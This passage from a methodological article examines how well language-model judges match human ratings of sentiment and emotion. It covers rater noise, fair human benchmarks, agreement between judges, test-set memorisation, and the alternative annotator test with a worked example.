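|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Dividing an observed correlation by √R_H gives an estimate of the judge's correlation with the true scores. A correlation of 0.70 with the mean of these three raters would become 0.81. The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the reliability estimate, and in small samples the figure can exceed 1.

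Rater noise can also make some qualities look harder for a judge than they are. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that judges correlated better with people on qualities that people agreed about more, such as completeness and helpfulness, and concluded that people and judges find the same qualities difficult. That may be right, but the attenuation formula predicts the same pattern for a judge that is equally good at assessing every quality.

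### A fair human benchmark

A judge's correlation with the mean rating isn't comparable to the average correlation between pairs of raters, though papers often compare them as though human agreement were a ceiling. If each rater has a reliability of 0.5, raters correlate with one another at 0.50, but a judge no better than one of them correlates at 0.61 with the mean of three. The judge appears to outperform individual raters only because a mean is less noisy than a single rater's scores.

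Ozturk Birim and colleagues compare their judge's correlation with the mean of the 16 managers (0.715) to the average correlation between pairs of managers (0.158), and conclude that the judge "substantially exceeded this benchmark".

Leaving out one rater at a time makes the comparison fair:

1. Set one rater aside and average the scores of the others.
2. Correlate the rater set aside with that average.
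3. Correlate the judge with the same average.
4. Repeat this for every rater, then compare the mean of the human correlations with the mean of the judge's.

The judge and the rater are now compared with the same reference. With three raters, each of reliability 0.5, a typical rater and an equally noisy judge would both correlate with that reference at 0.58, while a perfect judge would correlate at 0.82. Formal tests of whether a model may replace a rater build on this kind of comparison.

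For the 16 managers, the two formulas imply that a typical manager's ratings would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15. This benchmark is more than double the published one, but the judge's correlation of 0.715 is still about twice as high, so the conclusion holds.

Another fair approach is to compare the judge with each person separately, and the people with one another in pairs. In *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and three people scored the quality of 96 answers. Rho was 0.83 between the judge and each person, and 0.79, 0.81 and 0.90 between the pairs of people. On this task, the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

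In a study by Chi and colleagues, two clinically trained experts had a weighted kappa of 0.40 with each other on endorsement, while the judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' mean. Chi and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the judges outperformed the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's quirks. The experts agreed much better, at 0.80, about how far a reply soothed the user. The judges scored lower on this measure, at 0.67 and 0.72, even though comparison with the experts' mean gave them an advantage.

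### Items on which people disagree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, studied this pattern by splitting items according to how much the raters disagreed. One of their datasets, MNLI, contains about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, which labelled each pair 20 times, and its most common label counted as its answer. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha:

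| Raters who chose the majority label | Share of items | Raters with one another | Judge with the raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge's agreement with human raters is well below human agreement on the items where people were unanimous. It appears to match human agreement over all items only because of its apparent advantage on the items that people disagreed about.

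Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that picks labels at random. When two people disagree about an item, a third label can't lower the agreement on that item, because it either matches one of their labels or differs from both. If enough items are disputed, even random labels can therefore appear to agree with people as well as people agree with one another.

The human column partly reflects how the groups were formed. Human agreement has to be 1.00 on items with unanimous labels and near zero on the most disputed items, so the gap between the judge and the humans within a group doesn't measure how much better or worse than a person the judge is. The judge's own figures are more informative. On items where all five people gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time. Its 20 runs agreed at 0.97 on those items, so most of these errors were systematic, and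 asking again wouldn't have removed them.

Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model and MNLI doesn't measure sentiment, so the gap may be a different size for newer models judging sentiment. Another test used a rating scale, as studies of valence do. Three experts had rated the coherence of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5, and Mistral Large 2 rated the same summaries. Alpha between the judge and the experts' median was 0.49 for all the summaries but 0.35 for those on which all three experts agreed, while Spearman's rho rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

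The judge's compressed range of scores may explain why the two measures diverge. The judge never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries. The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale, so the summaries they rated unanimously probably included many with extreme ratings, which the judge ranked fairly well but scored too close to the middle.

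For valence, a researcher can split the items the same way, using the standard deviation of each item's ratings. Low agreement on items with a small standard deviation is a problem with the judge, while low agreement on the others may just reflect disagreement among the human raters.

### Averages over many texts

Comparing groups of texts, such as those written by different AI models, requires only the group averages to be right. Random errors on single texts largely cancel in an average, so a judge can agree with human raters much more closely about groups than about single texts.

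Suppose the judge and the raters agree only about what all of a model's texts have in common, and their scores are otherwise unrelated. If the correlation on single texts is r, the correlation between averages of m texts per model is

r_m = m · r / [1 + (m − 1) · r]

The Spearman-Brown formula applies here too, with texts in place of raters. A correlation of 0.25 on single texts becomes 0.80 for averages of 12 texts.

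*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports agreement at both levels. Each of 25 language models answered 20 prompts five times, giving 2,500 responses. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the responses for five behaviours, and none scored models from its own developer. A group of 151 people also rated 300 of the responses, giving 906 ratings in total.

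On single responses, the correlation between judges and people ranged from 0.14 for deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment) to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and refusal). For model averages, it ranged from 0.38 for deference to 0.78 for guardedness.

With 12 responses per model, the formula would have predicted 0.66 and 0.95. Agreement probably rose less than that because some of it reflected differences between prompts, not models. If judges and people both rate every model's answers to a risky question as cautious, their correlation on single responses rises without improving their agreement on which model is the most cautious.

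Contreras notes that the sample was deliberately chosen to widen the range of scores. It included responses with low, medium and high judge scores, which probably raised the correlations. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses, their correlation with the human averages for guardedness was 0.63 instead of 0.78. But that drop isn't due only to range, because the judges' averages then included responses that no person had rated.

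Rater noise matters at this level too. The judges' average verbosity scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' average word counts, compared with 0.44 for the human averages. Contreras takes this as evidence that judges rely too heavily on length. But the human averages had an estimated reliability of 0.31. Correcting for that unreliability raises their correlation with word count to 0.79 (0.44/√0.31), so noise could account for most of the gap.

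Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all of a group's texts, such as a judge giving extra points for one model's style. The judge can then agree with human raters less about groups than about individual texts, so a correlation at one level can't replace a correlation at the other.

### REGARD and the limits of agreement between judges

*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026) bases its main finding on such averages. The study prompted 19 language models, in Russian, to give opinions on 500 people, places, organisations, events, social groups and countries from the post-Soviet region. The main prompt requested four or five sentences with a clear evaluative stance. That prompt and two alternative wordings produced 28,500 responses in total.

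Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored each response's portrayal of its target from 0 to 1 on valence, arousal (how emotionally intense the portrayal is) and dominance (how powerful the target appears). Fifteen people also rated 300 of the responses, with three ratings per response. They didn't know which model had written a response or how the judges had scored it.

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
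|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the judges with mean of the raters (r) | 0.845 | 0.565 | 0.513 |
| Mean absolute error, judges against raters | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.164 |
| Raters with one another (alpha) | 0.527 | 0.284 | 0.207 |
| Judge with judge, single responses (r) | 0.887 | 0.461 | 0.675 |

Valence has the highest correlation with the raters but also the largest error, about one point on a scale from 1 to 7. This is probably because the portrayals vary widely in valence. Those of earthquakes and of beloved monuments, for example, are so far apart that even sizeable errors leave their order mostly intact.

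Rater noise explains only part of the weaker result for arousal. If we take alpha as the reliability of one rater, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.88 for valence and 0.74 for arousal. The judges came very close to this limit for valence but reached only about three quarters of it for arousal.

The main finding nevertheless concerns arousal, which varied more across the models than valence did. Average valence ranged from 0.61 to 0.76, and average arousal from 0.34 for YandexGPT to 0.58 for GLM-4.7. Chetvergov and colleagues sorted the models into "evasive", "moderate" and "expressive" groups, which differed mainly in arousal and didn't follow the models' country of origin. Models that gave generic answers more often had lower arousal (r = −0.81), but the evasive and expressive groups still differed in arousal by 0.14 without those answers.

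This finding depends on arousal scores, and the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.46 on single responses. Chetvergov and colleagues defend the finding by pointing out that the judges ranked the 19 models by average arousal almost identically, with a rho of 0.93. The two figures are compatible because, with 500 responses per model, the averaging formula yields 0.93 from a correlation of just 0.03 on single responses, provided that correlation comes from differences between models. The high rho shows that random error has little effect on the ranking.

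A high correlation between two judges doesn't show that their ranking of models is right, because the judges can share a bias. Suppose that each judge's average score for a model reflects the model's true arousal plus a shared error, such as a tendency to score certain stock phrases as intense. If the true differences between models and the shared errors vary equally and are unrelated, the two judges would correlate at nearly 1 across models, but each would correlate with the truth at only 0.71. Collecting more responses per model would increase the agreement between the judges without bringing either closer to the truth.

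Chetvergov and colleagues accept that their evidence can't exclude this. They argue that because the judges come from different model families, a shared bias would have to come from something common in their training data. They say this and the matching rankings "mitigate but do not eliminate" the concern. They also acknowledge that neither judge comes from the region, and that both may portray its people and events differently from how local audiences see them. As a check, they recommend a broader panel of raters from across the region.

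An example in the paper shows how a shared bias could arise. The two judges gave a response about the scientist Lotfi Zadeh a mean arousal score of 0.50, while people gave it 0.25. Chetvergov and colleagues attribute the gap to phrases such as "enormous contribution", which express importance more than emotion. If some models use such phrases more often, both judges could overrate the arousal of those models' responses. The link between generic answers and low arousal has a similar weakness, because the same judge, Qwen, assigned both the arousal scores and the "generic" labels.

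Contreras found a hint of a shared bias in a different setting. The 25 models also filled in questionnaires about their own behaviour, and their self-reported responsiveness to users correlated at 0.53 with the judges' scores but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. The judges may therefore have something in common with other language models that people don't share. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several the study could have tested, so it may be due to chance. Contreras notes, though, that agreement between judges could not have revealed a shared bias.

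Averaging the human ratings by model would test the REGARD ranking more directly than a second judge does. The 300 rated responses come to about 16 per model. If the raters' arousal scores for one model's responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, that model's average would have a standard error of 0.05. That is too imprecise to order models in the middle of the ranking. But the top and bottom models differ by 0.24, so the averages could show whether people also find GLM-4.7's responses more intense than YandexGPT's.

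## How closely models match human sentiment ratings

The claim that language models can replace paid raters goes back to 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled text more accurately than crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. Ziems and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 25 social science tasks, were more cautious. They concluded that the models couldn't beat smaller classifiers trained for each task but agreed with people well enough to work alongside human annotators, according to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). In 2024, Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues found that models did well on simple sentiment but struggled with more complex emotion.

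Studies from 2025 and 2026 report correlations of 0.29 to 0.90 between model and human ratings of valence. The spread seems to depend more on which texts and human reference ratings a study uses than on which model it tests.

### Words, images and clear sentences

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, found the closest match. They took words and photographs that large groups of people had rated in earlier studies and had five models do the same rating task 20 times each. GPT-4o's average valence ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 for words and 0.89 for one set of images. For arousal, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.81.

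Rating single words favours a high correlation with human ratings. Collections of rated words usually range from very unpleasant to very pleasant, and averaging over many people removes most of the rater noise. A single word also has no negation or irony to misread. Even the small models reached correlations of at least 0.86 when they rated how happy a word was.

A model's 20 ratings of an item varied less than the ratings of different people. Running one model 20 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 20 people when measuring how much opinions differ.

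*Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025) used short texts instead of words. Thirty-three people, most of them academics, rated 100 texts from 1 to 5, with 25 for each of sentiment, emotional intensity, sarcasm and political leaning. Seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, rated the same texts.

| | Sentiment | Emotional intensity | Sarcasm |
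|---|---|---|---|
| People with one another (alpha) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Models with one another (alpha) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Mean human rating | 3.19 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| Mean model rating | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.89 |

Only the difference in emotional intensity was statistically significant, and it depended on the model. GPT-4 averaged 3.43, almost the same as people, while GPT-3.5 averaged 3.00.

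Bojić and colleagues conclude that models, especially GPT-4, can effectively replicate human analysis of sentiment. But none of these figures compares a model's score for a text with people's scores for the same text. Models could agree with one another and have the same average as people while giving high scores to different texts than people do. This is quite possible for sarcasm but very unlikely for sentiment, because the texts included such clear cases as "I hate everything about this product" and "I absolutely love this place!"

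The alphas for sarcasm are also low because the sarcasm texts differed less from one another. The human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.07 for sarcasm, compared with 1.44 for intensity and 1.60 for sentiment. Together with the alphas, these figures suggest that people found sarcasm hard to rate, but not much harder than intensity. Different people's ratings of the same text had an estimated standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points for both, and less than 0.4 for sentiment.

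### Why the smallest error came with the lowest correlation

Agreement is lower on sentences that weren't written or chosen for clarity. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 2,000 sentences from *EmoBank* on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model rated each sentence 40 times.

| Model | Mean absolute error (valence, arousal and dominance together) | Correlation with people on valence |
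|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.49 |

Qwen3-8B had the smallest error and the lowest correlation because its scores stayed close to the middle of the scale. Their standard deviations on the three dimensions were 0.24 to 0.34, about half those of the human reference (0.48 to 0.68). Since people also rated most sentences near the middle, Qwen's scores were rarely far from theirs.

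The earlier formula for mean squared error reproduces this effect. Suppose the human reference has a standard deviation of 0.6 and neither of two judges has an offset. A judge whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.49 with the reference has an error of 0.27. A judge whose ratings vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.67, has a larger error of 0.45, although it orders the sentences better.

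The bolder judge is nevertheless more useful if some human ratings are available. Shrinking its scores towards their mean until their standard deviation is 0.4 would reduce its error to 0.20. Rescaling would barely help the cautious judge, because its scores already have about the right spread for such a low correlation.

The narrow range of the sentences and the smaller number of raters (typically five to seven per sentence) probably also explain part of the gap between these correlations and the 0.90 for single words.

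### Reviews, student comments and song lyrics

*Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, by Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, compares GPT-4o's polarity labels with human ratings for about 150,000 sentences and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a public collection of film reviews. At least three crowd workers had rated each text on a 25-point scale. The researchers rescaled the mean ratings to run from 0 to 1, and counted those up to 0.4 as negative and those above 0.6 as positive.

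| Raters' label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 82.6% | 16.8% | 0.5% |
| Neutral | 25.1% | 68.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive | 5.0% | 31.3% | 63.6% |

GPT-4o matched the raters on 71% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.56. It chose the opposite polarity for fewer than 2%, so nearly all the disagreements were between neutral and either positive or negative. The model also leaned negative, labeling 24% of the texts positive, compared with 33% for the raters.

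The cut-offs may explain some of that lean. GPT-4o gave a negative label to 2,505 texts that counted as positive, but only 227 of those had a mean human rating of 0.8 or more. People had rated most of the others only mildly positive.

*LLM sentiment quantification reveals selective alignment with human course-evaluation raters* (2026) compared OpenAI models and two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 1,000 student comments about university courses. Some models came close to the reliability of human raters with little or no training data, while others remained unreliable even after training.

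The correlation of 0.29 comes from *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026), in which three people and three models rated the valence of song lyrics line by line. It compares GPT with only one of the three people, so rater noise lowers it more than it would lower a correlation with an average. Gemini and LLaMA correlated with each other at 0.69, yet the models' valence ratings for a line were further apart than the people's. The models probably ranked the lines similarly but used different parts of the scale.

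### Models released in 2026

More recent models do very well on polarity, even in a language with little training data. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026) uses sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists. Two people independently labelled 5,614 of them on a five-point scale, and five models did the same in early October 2026. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. With three categories, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.90, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.88. The best classifier trained on the Nepali labels also scored 0.88. Opus 5.5 confused positive with negative in only 0.4% of the test sentences.

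These scores leave out the hardest sentences. The two people agreed on the polarity of only 65.5% of the sentences that both could label, and Baral and colleagues kept only the sentences they agreed on for the benchmark. On the 1,704 discarded sentences, a judge can match at most one of the two people. In the best case, Opus 5.5 would match one person on every discarded sentence and, as in the test, match 89% of the agreed labels. Its average agreement with the two people over all the sentences would then be about 76%, which is higher than the 65.5% agreement between the two people.

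Opus 5.5 also had the highest score on the five-point scale when either person's label counted as correct, 0.84 against 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5.5 read the sentences in batches of 40 to 60, while the other models read them one at a time. Batching may have helped Opus 5.5, since Ghafouri and Ferrara's judge gave much steadier scores when it read several posts together.

Progress on emotion labels has been slower. Ibrahim and Zaki gave 19 recent models the tests that Ziems and colleagues had used, including one that asks for one of six emotions. On that test, Claude Opus 5 had the highest macro-F1, at 61.9 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.2. Fourteen of the 19 models scored lower than GPT-4 had in 2023 (50.6). A small classifier trained on the dataset's own labels had reached 71.6.

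A likely reason for the slow progress is that the boundaries between emotions are partly a matter of convention. A classifier trained on a dataset learns where its annotators drew the lines, while a model given only a prompt has to guess. The newer models are unlikely to understand emotion less well than GPT-4. On a test of figurative language, the best score rose from GPT-4's 17.5 to 92.5, though GPT-4 scored below chance, which suggests that some of its answers were in the wrong format.

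### Repeatability and accuracy

Researchers sometimes run a judge several times and cite matching answers as evidence of quality. Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, measured this consistency with 14 models and 1,350 financial news articles. Each model judged five times, with the temperature at zero, whether each article would have a positive or negative effect on the company's share price the next day. Most models gave the same answer all five times for about 90 to 98% of the articles. The lowest figure was 76%, for a small DeepSeek model.

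Megahed and colleagues then checked the models' answers against two outside standards. The first was the news provider's labels, which it produces by searching headlines and subtitles for keywords. The models matched 76 to 88% of these. The second was whether the share price then did better than the American stock market as a whole. The models were right about half the time, no better than chance.

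Neither share prices nor keyword labels are human ratings of sentiment. Share prices respond to much else besides the news, and a model can match keyword labels by relying on conspicuous words. The smallest Gemma model matched 88% of the keyword labels, while a version 27 times larger matched only 82%, perhaps because the smaller model relied more on those words. The larger version was the most repeatable of all 14 models, giving identical answers for 98.4% of the articles.

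Repeating a request reveals only the errors that change between runs. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of the text's true score, a fixed misreading of that text and a small random error. If these three parts are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.02, two runs will correlate at 2 / 2.02 = 0.99, but the judge's scores will correlate with the true scores at only 1 / √2.02 = 0.70. The models that Bojić and colleagues tested had intraclass correlations of at least 0.99 between repeated runs for sentiment, but a judge that misreads many texts the same way every time could do so too.

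Poor repeatability limits accuracy. By Spearman's attenuation formula, the correlation between a single run and any reference can't exceed the square root of the judge's reliability. GPT-4's intraclass correlation for sarcasm was 0.30, so its limit would be about 0.55.

Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence, but both models can make the same mistake. For *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026), a collection of public statements, two models from different companies labelled the valence of each sentence. They agreed on 75.9% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.63. If each sentence has one correct label, at least one model was wrong about the remaining 24%, but the figures don't show how often both were wrong. Two trained people are labelling about 400 of the sentences to find out.

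### What makes a text hard to score

Models match people best when the writer states a feeling explicitly. Besides the *EmoBank* sentences, Inoshita and colleagues had their four models label 2,000 Reddit comments from *GoEmotions*, a public dataset with 27 emotions plus "neutral". The models' labels correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people usually express with "thanks", but at only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval.

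To test this idea, Inoshita and colleagues gave each emotion a "transparency" score. The score combined how close the comments were in meaning to the emotion's name with how many of them contained a word that an emotion dictionary lists for it. Transparency correlated at 0.51 with human-model agreement across the 28 categories. The dictionary half alone correlated at only 0.28, which wasn't statistically significant, so explicit vocabulary is only part of the explanation.

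Messerschmidt and colleagues looked for other causes of disagreement by reading 457 film review texts that GPT-4o and the raters had given opposite polarities. Only 30 were sarcastic texts that GPT-4o rated as positive, such as "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit". Mixed feelings were more common, appearing in 72 texts, including one that called a film a "worthy and devastating experience". A further 103 texts fitted no category.

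Diplomatic wording can also hide mixed feelings. In the Russian-language study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the language models gave a passage about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan a valence of 0.90, while people noticed its ambivalence and gave it 0.43.

Missing context accounted for 175 of the 457 film texts. Some were positive only for a certain audience, such as children. Others praised something other than the film, as in "The video game is a lot more fun than the film", which GPT-4o labelled positive. It also labelled praise for a film's "powerful commentary on how governments lie" negative. In both cases, GPT-4o seems to have confused the tone of the text with the writer's opinion of the film. The prompt referred to the sentiment of "the entire text" and didn't name the film as the target, so a more specific prompt might have prevented some of these errors.

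Many of the texts were also fragments. People rated "Going to win any academy awards" as very positive, but GPT-4o labeled it negative. The model may have treated it as part of the common phrase "not going to win any academy awards."

The raters weren't always right either. Two of the researchers judged the 457 texts and sided with GPT-4o on 44%. They sided with it on 71% of the texts that it had called positive and the raters negative, but on only 18% of the reverse cases. The selection of texts probably explains much of this difference. Of the texts that raters had found positive, the researchers had kept only those rated at least 0.8, while many of the texts that raters had found negative were rated just under 0.4, close to neutral.

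The language of the text seems to matter less for the best models than for small ones. In the Nepali test, macro-F1 was 0.90 for Opus 5.5 and 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The Russian study's correlation of 0.845 for valence is also higher than any English result from *EmoBank*. But these studies used different texts, raters and models. Measuring the effect of language alone would require the same texts in two languages, with new human ratings for each.

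Finally, agreement falls when models are compared with people's reports of their own feelings. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used emotion recognition models trained on observers' labels to predict how speakers had described their own feelings. Concordance was about 0.3 for valence and close to zero for activation, which corresponds to arousal. For valence, it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the content was personally significant to the speaker.

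Language models are only modestly better than human observers at identifying the emotions that writers report. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, the models had the same precision (0.38) as readers who resembled the writer. The models had a higher F1 because they found 50% of the emotions the writers had reported, while those readers found 29%. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their labels only slightly.

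### What disagreement between people reveals

Disagreement among raters can show that a text has more than one reasonable reading, but a mean or majority label discards it. Inoshita and colleagues tested whether models reproduce this disagreement by comparing, for each Reddit comment, the distribution of labels from three to five people with the distribution of a model's 40 answers. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. It averaged between 0.45 and 0.59 for the four models.

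The models' uncertainty was also a poor guide to human disagreement. Inoshita and colleagues used entropy to measure how much each set of labels varied. The entropy of a model's answers correlated with the entropy of people's answers at only 0.20 to 0.24. So a model may give the same answer every time for a text that human readers disagree about.

A small RoBERTa classifier trained on *GoEmotions* did better, with a divergence of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47. Its training labels came from the same annotators, and its training data may have included some of the test comments. Even so, its results show that human disagreement is partly predictable from the text. Only three to five people rated each comment, so chance also affects how much they appear to disagree, which limits the correlation any model could reach.

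Annotators sometimes disagree because of habits that have little to do with the text. In the Nepali study, one annotator labeled 45% of the sentences "neutral" and the other 29.5%. The first annotator called almost half of the other's positive sentences neutral, but the two chose opposite polarities for only 2.4% of all sentences. A judge could therefore look too positive or too negative depending on which annotator supplied the reference labels. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* suggests that annotators may also disagree because some focus on the words while others try to put themselves in the writer's place. It concludes that enthusiasm for using models as sentiment annotators is premature.

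Agreement also depends on the raters' expertise. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of the language of evaluation, models agreed with senior researchers more closely than trainee linguists did on some categories. Agreement was still moderate at best for both.

Statistical methods can estimate a judge's errors without treating any one person as correct. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy* did this for 801 tweets about public health measures such as those against COVID-19. Five people labelled every tweet as supportive, neutral or opposed, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.44. A latent class analysis treats the true label as unknown and infers it from the pattern of everyone's answers. It estimated that the language model detected 63% of the opposed tweets, while most of the annotators detected between 54% and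 61%. But the model also wrongly flagged about 16% of the other tweets as opposed, while no annotator wrongly flagged more than 6%. Someone searching for opposed tweets might accept these false alarms, but a count of opposed tweets would be too high unless the missed ones offset them.

### Test sets in the training data

Many of these tests use public datasets that are older than the models. The word ratings date from 1999, the film reviews from 2013, *EmoBank* from 2017 and *GoEmotions* from 2020. If a model was trained on the texts and their human labels, it may have partly memorized the answers and would then agree with people more than it would on new texts. Training on a text without its label is less of a problem, although the training data may also include discussions that make the text's meaning clearer.

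Messerschmidt and colleagues accept that GPT-4o had probably seen the film review labels. They argue that this didn't undermine their analysis, because the model still differed from the raters. That argument is reasonable for a study of why the two disagree, but it doesn't make the 71% agreement trustworthy. A model that had memorized some of the labels would still get others wrong, and might agree with people less often on new reviews.

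Agreement is also high on newer test sets. Baral and colleagues included tweets from as late as August 2026 and tested their models in early October, so the human labels are very unlikely to have been in the training data. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's validation sample also used newly written sentences. Megahed and colleagues chose articles from January to March 2025 because the training data for all their models ended earlier.

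Old test sets also don't always produce high scores. The test of six emotions has been public for years, yet most of the 2026 models scored lower on it than GPT-4 had. If they had memorised its labels, they should have done much better. To check a particular judge for memorisation, a researcher can have people rate texts written after the model's training data ends, along with older texts of the same kind from a public dataset. If the judge agrees with people much better on the old texts, and the ratings of both sets are similar in range and reliability, memorisation is a likely cause.

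## Tests of whether a model may replace a human rater

A researcher cannot tell from a correlation alone whether a judge may replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that nobody has established how high the correlation must be. Their results suggest that no single threshold would work. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of prompt quality correlated at only 0.46 with people's, yet it was an acceptable substitute for 12 of the 13 raters. Gemini 1.5 Flash's scores for photographs of skin lesions correlated at 0.70, but it was an acceptable substitute for only one of the six raters. The raters themselves correlated at 0.77 on the lesions and 0.41 on the prompts, so the human standard was much higher for the lesions.

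A decision rule therefore has to compare the judge with individual people, as the leave-one-out correlation does, and allow for chance. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because it may find no difference between a judge and a rater only because the sample is too small, which can let a bad judge pass. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the judge is worse than the rater by more than a margin chosen in advance, and the judge passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. With this test, too small a sample makes a good judge fail instead.

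### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test needs at least three raters who have rated the same items. It works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, measure how well the judge and that rater each match the remaining raters. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label. For numbers, it is the root mean squared difference from their scores, so whoever is closer to their mean does better.
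3. Calculate ρ_J, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and ρ_R, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_J is greater than ρ_R − ε, where ε is the margin.
5. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin reflects the cost of human ratings, because a judge that is slightly worse but much cheaper may still be the sensible choice. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.

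The test statistic in step 4 is

t = (ρ_R − ρ_J − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items. To get s, the researcher gives each item a value of 1 if the rater did better, −1 if the judge did better and 0 for a tie, and takes the standard deviation. Testing several raters also gives chance several opportunities, so a correction makes each test stricter. With three raters, a judge that wins against exactly two of them needs a p-value of at most 0.018 against both.

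Suppose that three crowd workers and a judge rate 100 customer comments from 1 to 7, and that the sample contains 20 comments of each of these kinds:

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain complaint | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Praise | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mixed comment | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Mild complaint | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sarcastic complaint | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

With rater A set aside, the mean of B and C for a plain complaint is 2. The judge matches it exactly and A is a point away, so the judge does better. The judge also does better on mild complaints, A does better on sarcastic ones, and they tie on the other two kinds. The full results, with a margin of 0.1, are:

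| Rater set aside | ρ_J | ρ_R | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.99 | below 0.001 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −3.99 | below 0.001 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.57 | 0.06 |

The judge wins against A and B, so it passes. It did as well as C but doesn't win against C, because 100 comments are too few to rule out a shortfall of 0.1.

Yet this judge mistook every sarcastic complaint for praise. Its scores are 1.07 points too high on average and correlate at only 0.44 with the raters' mean score. It passes because the test counts how often the judge is further from the other raters than a person is, not how much further. A researcher who relies on the test should also report the signed bias and look at the items with the largest errors.

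### Which judges passed

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 and ten datasets, two of which used restaurant reviews. All six passed on the star rating a review implied, and GPT-4o won against nine of the ten crowd workers. Five of the six passed on sentiment towards the food, service, noise and ambiance.

The models did less well on other tasks. None passed the test for judging the quality of summaries until the prompt included four rated examples, and then two passed. When the models assessed replies to queer teenagers seeking support, all of them passed the test for sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten questions. The questions they struggled with often required emotional understanding or knowledge of the context.

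Whether a model passes depends heavily on the margin. In a comparison of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3. With a margin below 0.05, they failed on every dataset except the star ratings, so the result for sentiment depends less on the margin than the others do. A smaller margin also requires more items. Judges that passed usually needed fewer than 100 items with a margin of 0.2 and 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1.

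A judge can also pass by always giving the most common answer. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency, so a program that always gave the top score would tie on at least 89% of the items. Mistral's small model also gave mostly top scores, and it passed on consistency even though its ratings had an overall correlation of 0.12 with the experts'. The same could happen with a set of mostly positive reviews. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each item by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that each label has the same total weight.

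### Raters who labelled different texts

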